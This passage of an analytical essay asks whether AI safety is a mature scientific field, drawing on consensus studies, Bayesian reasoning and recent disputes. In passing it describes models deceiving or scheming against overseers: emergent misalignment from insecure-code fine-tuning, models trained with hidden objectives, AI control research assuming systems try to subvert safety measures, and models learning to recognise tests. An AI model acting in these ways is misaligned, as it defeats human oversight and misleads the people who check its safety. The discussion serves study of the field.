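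Cole's team also concluded that the new ratings would have reversed a quarter of the decisions, and that a proposal's fate was about half luck. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was exaggerated because each average came from only about four reviewers, and averages from larger groups would have matched better. He also pointed out that the foundation used both a panel and postal reviews for economics, but the experiment did not repeat the panel stage.

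Harnad mostly objected to how the team described the amount of disagreement. For a comparison between fields, the small samples are a more serious problem. With 50 proposals, an observed correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value between about 0.41 and 0.77. Even if physicists agreed considerably more than economists do, an experiment of this size might well miss the difference.

Later evidence is more favourable to Cole. Discover's *Does peer review work* reports a pooled analysis of how often reviewers agree about manuscripts. Agreement was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did not differ between natural science, medicine and social science. In a commentary printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), Cole cites the editors of a leading physics journal, where the two referees agreed about whether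 to publish in only 10 to 15 percent of cases.

If Cole is right, an outsider who looks only at new work will find disagreement in every field. Outsiders are probably more likely to mistake this disagreement for immaturity in AI safety than in physics, because most AI safety literature is recent and the field has few old textbooks. But Cole's findings don't show that fields are equally mature. He agreed that physicists share a larger core of accepted knowledge, and a paradigm belongs in that core.

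### Footnotes and vocabulary

Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, looked for signs of consensus in 28,893 papers that journals in 12 disciplines published at the start of 2012. They expected papers in high-consensus fields to be shorter, to have more authors, and to cite newer work and fewer books, because their authors have less to justify. They also counted how many references each paper shared with the others.

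On nearly every measure, biology came between the physical and the social sciences. Molecular biology and biochemistry were closer to physics than botany, zoology and ecology were. This suggests that both sides of Chargaff's quarrel belonged to fields with fairly high agreement by the time of the study, though not necessarily in the 1960s.

The measures of consensus are indirect. A physics paper might have many authors because the equipment is expensive, and sociologists might write long papers because their teachers did. Fanelli and Glänzel think that custom can't explain the whole pattern, since no author controls how references cluster across thousands of papers. They also admit that quantitative studies of science like theirs "are rather soft".

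They found that papers in the physical sciences tended to share several references with a small number of other papers, while papers in the social sciences shared references more widely and more randomly. So the literature of a high-consensus science may consist of many tight clusters rather than one uniform body. This fits Kuhn's later view that paradigms belong to small communities, but it doesn't show whether members of neighbouring clusters argue about jurisdiction.

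Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, tried to measure consensus from vocabulary. They took the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles in eight disciplines from 1991 to 2011. They reasoned that people who share theories and methods will keep using the same words, and calculated

consensus = 1 − (entropy of the words used ÷ highest possible entropy for that vocabulary)

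Entropy here measures how evenly a field's writers use the words in their vocabulary. Suppose a field has a vocabulary of four words. If each makes up 25 percent of the text, entropy is at its highest and the consensus score is 0. If one word makes up 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the score is about 0.32.

Physics scored highest, followed by chemistry, mathematics, biology, economics, psychology, sociology and political science. Evans and colleagues also measured how much each field's most common words stayed the same from one three-year period to the next, and how quickly its other words changed. In fields with more consensus, the most common words were more stable and the other words changed faster.

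The amount of text may explain part of the ranking. In the last period, the physics sample contained about 983,000 words and the sociology sample about 58,000. A larger sample contains many more rare words, which raise the highest possible entropy but hardly change the actual entropy, so its consensus score tends to be higher. The disciplines rank in nearly the same order by consensus as by number of words, although mathematics scores higher on consensus than biology with half as much text. Evans and colleagues got similar results from broader samples of each discipline, but broader samples would not necessarily remove the problem.

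### Consensus is not the same as settled borders

Each of these studies measures something different:

| Study | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Lodahl and Gordon | How much consensus researchers think there is |
| Cole | How far reviewers and others agree about new work |
| Fanelli and Glänzel | Features of papers that may reflect consensus |
| Evans and colleagues | How concentrated and stable a field's vocabulary is |

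To compare disciplines, researchers first have to decide which papers or people belong to each. Fanelli and Glänzel used a database's existing categories. Evans and colleagues used the narrowest journal labels they could from the same database. They explain that disciplines have "poorly defined borders" and that even their members debate what belongs inside. They make this remark in passing, not as a finding, but it refers to disciplines in general, including physics and chemistry.

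These studies therefore fix the borders in advance and measure what is inside them. Psychoanalysts who trained together and wrote for the same journals might score well on shared vocabulary even while disagreeing about infants. Biochemists and molecular biologists could both score well while arguing over which of them should study DNA.

Economics suggests that a field's borders might affect measurements of its consensus. Its core vocabulary was steadier than biology's and nearly as steady as that of mathematics. Evans and colleagues think this may be because economists have come to use more mathematical models and have strengthened their field's borders against the other social sciences through citations and professional norms. If members of a field rarely cite outsiders, their language will probably become more uniform, whether or not they learn more about their subject.

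A proper test would start with a random sample of research specialties. One group of judges would rate how disputed each specialty's borders are, and another group, without seeing those ratings, would rate how much its members agree on foundations. The judges would also need a rule for how serious a dispute must be to count, because almost every field has some border dispute but perhaps only a few have serious ones.

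### A simulated science

Balietti and colleagues studied the related question of why fields with many rival schools tend to progress slowly. The schools might slow progress, slow progress might produce the schools, or a third factor might cause both. Real disciplines are hard to experiment on, so the researchers simulated one on a computer.

Their simulation has 100 scientists, whose opinions are points on a flat surface with the correct answer in the middle. At each step, the scientists' opinions shift in response to evidence (modelled as a pull towards the correct answer), the example of colleagues whose opinions are close enough to their own, and random error.

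The results depended heavily on how close colleagues had to be for the simulated scientists to listen to them. The scientists started in a square with sides of length 1. When they listened to anyone within a radius of 0.15 or more, they almost always reached a consensus. When the radius was only 0.03, they usually split into separate schools and stayed further from the truth. A stronger pull from the evidence led to fewer schools and faster progress.

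Balietti and colleagues then started some simulations with the scientists already divided into schools. Having more schools at the start slowed progress, especially when scientists listened only to people close to them. Starting closer to the truth had almost no effect on the number of schools later, so lack of progress did not cause division in the simulations.

The simulated scientists all work on one question that has one answer, and none of them asks whether it belongs to their field, so the results are about schools of thought rather than borders between fields. The results also depend on assumptions that may not hold for real scientists, who can read a rival's paper without changing their minds. Still, the simulation gives some reason not to treat agreement as success, because the scientists sometimes reached a consensus far from the correct answer when the evidence had only a weak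 influence on them.

It also suggests that closing a field's borders could leave the field with more schools of thought and less progress, if researchers then pay attention only to people who already think as they do. A field that admits only specialists could avoid this if its members still read outsiders' work, so the risk depends on how members behave as well as on the border.

### How much should a dispute change our minds?

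How strongly border disputes suggest that a field is immature depends on how many mature fields also have them. A field is "mature" here if its members agree on its foundations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the share of mature fields with disputes matters. Nobody has measured that share or the other inputs, so all the values used are illustrative.

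Suppose that someone starts out 70 percent confident that a field is immature, and that 95 percent of immature fields have border disputes. Then imagine 1,000 such fields. Of these, 700 are immature, and 665 of the 700 have disputes. The other 300 are mature. If 60 percent of mature fields have disputes, that adds another 180, for a total of 845 fields with disputes. The chance that a field with a dispute is immature is therefore

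665 ÷ (665 + 180) ≈ 79 percent

If only 10 percent of mature fields have disputes, they add 30 instead of 180, and the chance is

665 ÷ (665 + 30) ≈ 96 percent

So the same dispute could be weak evidence or quite strong evidence. The table gives the results for other values, and also for a field without any dispute:

| Mature fields with disputes | Chance of immaturity after finding a dispute | Chance of immaturity after finding none |
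|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 11% |
| 30% | 88% | 14% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

Most of the 79 percent comes from the starting point of 70 percent. A person who cites border disputes as evidence that the field is probably immature may be relying mainly on what they already believed. The starting point needs evidence of its own, such as whether the field's researchers have produced solutions that others can build on.

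The last column seems to show that settled borders are good evidence of maturity, even if disputes are poor evidence of immaturity. If 60 percent of mature fields have disputes, finding none lowers the probability of immaturity from 70 to 23 percent. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5 percent of immature fields have settled borders. If 20 percent do, perhaps because some control their own training as psychoanalysts did, finding no dispute lowers the probability only to 54 percent, and finding one raises it only to 76 percent.

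Abbott's theory of professions suggests that a high share of mature fields have border disputes, and so does the remark by Evans and colleagues. The social psychologist Donald Campbell, whose 1969 essay Jacobs (2021) discusses in *In Defense of Disciplines*, wrote of the "ethnocentrism of disciplines", meaning that academics show the partisanship of tribes and nations in dealing with other departments. He did not limit this to young fields. His main worry was that disciplines look inward and neglect important topics that fall between them, so some borders may be quiet only because nobody wants the topics there. These are the judgements of people who study academic disputes for a living, and they may overestimate how common the disputes are. Even so, a share of 10 percent looks too low, and one above half seems plausible.

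### When the stakes are high

Public stakes complicate the comparison because they give more groups a reason to claim a problem, regardless of how much anyone knows about it. When a problem affects many people, governments and charities spend money on it, officials look for advisers, and journalists want someone to quote. Each group then has more to lose if another group gets the problem.

The argument over how Covid-19 spreads is an example of a dispute between established fields. Physicists and engineers who study airborne particles had long used different definitions from doctors who specialise in controlling infections, but few other people noticed until the pandemic made the difference matter. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that the virus was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists supported an open letter saying that people could catch it from small particles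 that drift through the air. The argument was partly about the evidence and partly about whose methods and definitions should guide public advice.

Public attention can prolong a dispute even when little money or safety depends on the outcome. Pearson reports that in 2026 the head of NASA told a congressional hearing that he wanted to make Pluto a planet again. Some Americans have argued that Pluto should remain a planet because an American discovered it. The question of whether a helium atom is a molecule seems unlikely to attract a similar campaign.

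High stakes can keep borders open, but they can also lead a government to settle them by law, as American states did when they began to license doctors. Such a law may not come for decades, and groups have good reason to compete in the meantime.

If high stakes made jurisdictional disputes equally more common in mature and immature fields, disputes would be a weaker sign of immaturity. Stakes are more misleading if high-stakes fields also tend to be immature, which is plausible because societies fund work on urgent problems before anyone knows how to solve them. Stakes would then be a confounder, making disputes and immaturity occur together even if neither caused the other.

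Another invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 90 percent of high-stakes fields and 20 percent of low-stakes fields have border disputes, and that maturity makes no difference at all. Suppose also that 80 percent of immature fields have high stakes, compared with 30 percent of mature ones. The share of fields with disputes is then

immature: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

mature: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

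Disputes would be almost twice as common in immature fields, so a survey that ignored the stakes would show a clear link. But among high-stakes fields, border disputes would be just as common in mature fields as in immature ones.

AI safety has very high stakes, so the relevant comparison is with other high-stakes fields, such as medicine and public health, rather than with organic chemistry. If 95 percent of immature high-stakes fields have jurisdictional disputes and 90 percent of mature ones do, a dispute raises the probability that AI safety is immature from, say, 70 percent to only 71 percent.

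It would also be a mistake to count AI safety researchers' disputes with ethicists, machine learning researchers, security specialists and safety engineers as separate evidence of immaturity, because the four disputes probably share a cause. If governments and companies began to spend heavily on AI safety and to ask for advice about it, all four groups would have had a reason to claim the field at about the same time, however much its researchers knew. If 95 percent of immature fields and 60 percent of mature ones have disputes, counting the four as independent would multiply the odds of immaturity by 95/60 four times instead of once, giving a probability of about 94 percent instead of 79.

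## What do more direct signs say about the maturity of AI safety?

If one can check directly whether AI safety researchers share achievements and standards, it matters less how often mature fields have border disputes. On the illustrative figures used earlier, finding such a dispute multiplies the odds that a field is immature by only about 1.6. It adds even less for someone who has already examined the field's standards, because a lack of shared standards is one of the things that cause these disputes.

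The direct signs are hard to interpret because someone has to decide which results count as achievements, and the people best qualified to decide usually have a stake in the answer.

### What researchers think of their own field

Alignment researchers have argued for years about how Kuhn's ideas apply to their field. Some accept that it is pre-paradigmatic and want it to reach normal science as soon as possible, because they doubt anyone can solve the alignment problem without agreed methods. They often see confusion about basic concepts as the main obstacle. Dovetail, for instance, describes many of its research problems as "deconfusion" or finding definitions.

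Others agree with the diagnosis but think it would be a mistake to force the field into a single paradigm. They compare alignment with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A trained reader can place a new result in complexity theory without knowing who wrote it, whereas in alignment the author's name is often the best clue to a paper's purpose. But alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem rather than explain a phenomenon, so a single paradigm could lead them astray. If everyone studied one abstraction, such as agency, they might understand it in fifty years and still have nothing to apply, and if everyone adopted one definition of a well-behaved AI, they might solve the wrong problem. On this view, it would be safer to keep several paradigms and state which part of the problem each addresses. Critics reply that hardly anyone has proposed imposing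 a single paradigm.

A third group thinks both sides misunderstand how a field gets a paradigm. In their view, it gets one when somebody solves a problem that rival schools also consider important, as Franklin did with the Leyden jar, not when researchers explain their assumptions to one another until they agree. They therefore think an alignment researcher should ask people in other camps which problems matter most to them, then try to solve one using the researcher's own approach.

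Other researchers think Kuhn's scheme is overrated. They point out that it rests largely on his own case studies and that he was mostly describing sciences that aim at discovery. AI safety researchers want to produce a powerful AI that is good for people, and supposedly agree about this aim while disagreeing about the means. The doubters also expect theories of AI agents to be messy, like much of biology, so a field could understand its subject fairly well without elegant laws. The claim about shared aims seems too generous, since Jha and colleagues found that researchers can disagree even about whether fewer hallucinations would be good. But the doubters are right that there were no capable artificial agents to study until recently, and Kuhn's scheme may fit the study of existing models' internals better than alignment as a whole.

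The third of these positions is the closest to Kuhn's text, and it suggests looking for results that rivals accept as progress on a problem they already wanted solved. However, researchers may call a result good because respected colleagues like it, and respect those colleagues because they like the right results. One proposed check is to take results that most researchers now regard as progress and find out what those researchers thought of them when they first appeared.

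### A result that others copied

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, is a good candidate for an exemplar. They fine-tuned a language model on examples of insecure code that came with no warning to the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans.

Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, describes this in its 2025 review as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. Researchers wanted to explain why such narrow training had such broad effects, and they could study the question on models that anyone can download. Some looked inside the models for patterns of activity that correspond to a bad "persona". Others tried the counterintuitive remedy of explicitly asking the model for the mild misbehaviour during training, so that it doesn't become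 more inclined to behave badly in general.

This looks rather like normal science on a small scale. People from several groups ran variations of one experiment and mostly agreed about what would count as an explanation. But the experiment revealed a problem rather than solving one the rival schools already shared. A researcher who worries mainly about superintelligent systems could accept every result and still doubt that the results have much to do with such systems.

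### Agendas with opposite assumptions

Arb's review also shows how widely the work is spread. Its reviewers went through every alignment paper posted to the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links by research agenda. For many agendas, they record a "theory of change", which is how the work is supposed to make AI safer and what assumptions that requires.

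Some of these assumptions conflict. "Iterative alignment" means adjusting a model's outputs step by step, as most large AI companies do. According to Arb, its supporters assume that progress will be smooth, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that dangerous abilities will be harder to produce than alignment. Researchers in AI control instead assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and trying to subvert safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work from them.

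These two groups may agree about the facts. A control researcher may assume the worst as a precaution, just as an engineer designs a bridge for a once-in-a-century flood without expecting one next week. But their different assumptions can lead them to judge the same result differently. Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies in tests. Someone working on iterative alignment would probably count this as progress. A control researcher might ask whether the model had become more honest or had learned to recognise the tests, since either could explain the result.

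The number of agendas is weaker evidence of immaturity than the conflict between their assumptions, since organic chemists also pursue hundreds of lines of work. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. They also think they mostly captured work that is already easy to write a paper about, so the field may be more confused than the review suggests.

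### Shared tests

AI safety researchers have many tests, but the tests tend to become less useful as models improve. Evaluators used to be able to argue that a model was safe because it could not do the steps needed for some harmful task, and so could not carry out the whole task. This argument stops working once the model can do nearly all the steps.

That has happened with tests of whether models can automate AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the AI company's document of the same name, notes that Anthropic's models now score too well on its best task-based tests in this area for the results to be informative. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction than before. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving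 rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Saturation alone doesn't show immaturity, since machine learning researchers have also replaced one benchmark after another and can agree that each new one is harder. Tests of whether a model is well behaved raise a different problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they already have enough situational awareness. So far, it reports, more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, such as compliance with their written specifications. It also sees little sign of serious scheming, so developers can use some models to monitor others.

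Researchers have made some progress on this problem by creating cases with known answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, failed. The exercise resembles the common tasks that helped machine learning researchers agree, and people with quite different views of alignment can accept the result, though they may still disagree about whether a planted goal resembles one that develops by accident.

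### Lists of problems

Researchers agree more about which problems they face than about how to tell when they have solved one. The Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, both drew on large international groups of experts. Arb indexes many research agendas by the standard problems they address. For example, human values are hard to specify, a model's goals may generalise badly to new situations, and a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. Researchers in the field evidently share much of their vocabulary.

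Mathematicians worked on David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems for decades without having to agree on much else, because they all accepted proof as the standard for a solution. A few of the problems were too vague for anyone to be sure what would count as a solution, and mathematicians still disagree about whether those are solved. Many problems in AI safety resemble the vague ones. Researchers could all agree that a system must not fool its supervisors but still disagree about what evidence would show that it wasn't doing so.

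Large expert groups also have a reason to write lists that everyone can sign, so some of the agreement may be about wording.

### Textbooks, courses and societies

AI safety is maturing quickly by institutional measures. Harvard students can take Barak's course on it, which has included a lecture by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both safety and ethics, two communities that often keep apart, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

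A textbook is potentially a better sign than a society, because it shows which solved problems students learn from. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. It has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and collective action problems. The book teaches a lot about risk, but much of its material comes from older fields. That is a sensible way to teach a subject that many disciplines share, though it does not suggest that AI safety has many solved problems of its own.

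This may be because researchers in other fields tend to take over the solutions, rather than because of a lack of success.

### How a solved problem leaves the field

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. Its inventors wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, without having to write a formula for a good backflip.

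The method has three main steps when applied to a language model:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it originally wrote.

In the second step, developers commonly assume that

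probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50 percent if both answers have the same score, about 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and about 88 percent if A scores two points higher. The reward model's scores start out wrong, and training changes them until they fit the comparisons people made.

The method made models better at following instructions, which companies wanted whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and it was soon in use across the industry. The count of papers mentioned earlier rose 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The count is rough because it is based on search terms, and machine learning as a whole also grew, but neither could explain more than a small part of the rise.

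Later researchers used the method as a pattern and varied it. Some replaced the human judges with AI models, and others wrote down principles for the judges to apply. In this respect, the method is probably the best exemplar AI safety has produced. It did not solve the alignment problem, because a model that learns to please its judges may learn to mislead them, but an exemplar can leave problems open, as Franklin's theory did.

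Success makes AI safety harder to assess from outside. Suppose a field has 20 open problems. Over ten years its members solve eight, which become part of machine learning, and eight new ones arise. Anyone who lists the field's problems at the end will again find 20, all unsolved, and might conclude that the field has made no progress. A field whose solved problems pass to other fields will always look immature, however fast it is progressing. Bertrand Russell made a similar point about philosophy in 1912, when he wrote that once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, people stop calling the subject philosophy.

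How people define the field can strengthen this effect. Arb's review excludes all security work and most work close to products and standards, so a safety technique that works well enough to become a routine security product may drop out of the review. Arb still counts iterative alignment, which grew largely out of human feedback, and estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on it full time. Whether AI safety has lost human feedback, its best-known success, therefore depends partly on who defines the field.

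Selection could also become an excuse, since astrologers might claim astronomy as the part of their subject that left. A field's defenders can use this argument fairly only if they name the results that left and show that the field's own members produced them. Learning from human feedback passes this test for AI safety, but one strong case does not show that there were many. Tracing what became of each problem that safety researchers were working on in, say, 2016 would be more informative.

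### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

METR and Anthropic recently disagreed about how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If the speed-up became large enough, models might improve faster than people could check them. Their disagreement is a chance to see whether two expert groups apply the same standards to the same evidence.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI-driven research acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

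In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than a factor of two. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

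The two organisations' positions were therefore close. They meant the same thing by acceleration, looked at much of the same data, and differed mainly over how to describe a number very close to the threshold. Their standards may even have been converging. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research by itself. By August, Anthropic was estimating that speed-up. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had.

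The measurement is much less certain than the agreement. METR used Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well.

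The distribution of difficulty affects how much improvement a higher test score represents. Suppose a model's score rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the tasks it newly solves are all about equally hard, a small improvement in ability could explain the whole rise. If they range from fairly easy to extremely hard, the model needed a much larger improvement. We may not be able to tell which is true from the scores alone, which is much the same problem that Breiman raised in statistics.

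The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Outsiders can do little to resolve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

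The two sides shared standards but had poor instruments and restricted evidence. In Kuhn's sense this is mildly encouraging, since they knew what they were trying to measure. An official who needs a reliable number has less reason to be encouraged. The case also provides little evidence about alignment, because both sides were measuring how quickly models become more capable, not whether they are safe.

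### Is perplexity a good measure of capability?

The second disagreement began in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure of how capable models are. Companies would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later stages teach the model to reason, write code and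 follow instructions.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the proposal but raises two problems. One is that companies divide text into pieces, or tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each needs 200 bits to encode it. The first divides the passage into 100 tokens, so it uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2², or 4. The second divides it into 80 tokens, so it uses 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The second model looks worse although it is not. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the bits by the number of characters instead of tokens, though they would also have to agree on which text to use.

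The other problem is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable.

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

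An outsider had already tested part of this objection. On 30 November, Ivanov reported in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* how quickly reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improve on Epoch AI's index if their perplexity stays the same. They improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models overall, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led those companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

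This exchange looks healthy. Both companies released data they would normally keep secret, they agree about what perplexity is, and someone outside both companies could express an objection as a number. The remaining dispute is largely about whether perplexity would make a good rule, and economists have similar arguments about inflation targets.

The less mature part of the proposal is the condition for crossing a limit. A company might use perplexity to see when it has reached a limit, but not to judge whether it understands its models well enough to continue. Pachocki wrote in an essay that September, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. No measure of how well a lab can align and monitor its models is as simple or as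 widely accepted as perplexity is for prediction. AI companies can argue productively about how capable their models are, but they have much less evidence about the models' safety.

### What would settle each border dispute?

These two disagreements suggest a test for the border disputes as well, which is whether the two sides agree on what would settle the matter. If they do, the dispute is poor evidence of immaturity, even if nobody has yet done the work needed to settle it. If they don't, they may disagree about what is worth doing, as a doctor and a patient's daughter might, and even a mature science could not resolve that by measurement. A dispute suggests immaturity only when the sides disagree about facts and reject each other's evidence.

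Most of the disputes contain some questions that pass the test and some that fail it:

| AI safety researchers and | Could settle together | Have no agreed way to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Security specialists | Whether an attack works and a defence stops it | Whether defences would hold against a model that is itself the attacker |
| Safety engineers | Whether a product is acceptably reliable in a specific use, once they agree on the acceptable risk | Whether a safety case can cover a catastrophe that has never happened |
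| Machine learning researchers | Whether a new method beats an older one on the same task | Whether a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted |
| AI ethicists | Whether a system makes more errors about some groups than others | How likely a future catastrophe is |

Many of the disputes don't appear in the table because they aren't about facts. People don't need experiments to decide whether prompt injection belongs to security, whether alignment papers should go through peer review before they appear, or what a government should call its institute. They can negotiate these questions or leave them open. The ethicists' complaint about priorities is partly a dispute like these, since two people could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about how much to spend preventing it. But the complaint also includes a factual claim, that attention to future risks reduces attention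 to present harms, which both sides could examine using surveys or funding records.

In each entry in the last column, researchers want to draw a conclusion about systems or situations they cannot observe from ones they can. They disagree about how far results from today's models carry over to more capable ones, and about how far a model's behaviour in a test shows what it would do elsewhere. Optimists think that methods that work on current models will probably keep working with some adjustment, while pessimists think that success on a weak model may be no guide at all to a strong one, and that the first real test could come too late to learn from. More tests on weak models would not necessarily resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what such tests can show.

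This is evidence of immaturity, and the main evidence that the disputes over jurisdiction provide. But the same question also divides people who work on iterative alignment from those who work on control, and many of them have the same training, read the same forum and work for the same companies. Alignment researchers would still disagree about it even if security specialists, engineers and ethicists all gave up their claims to AI safety.
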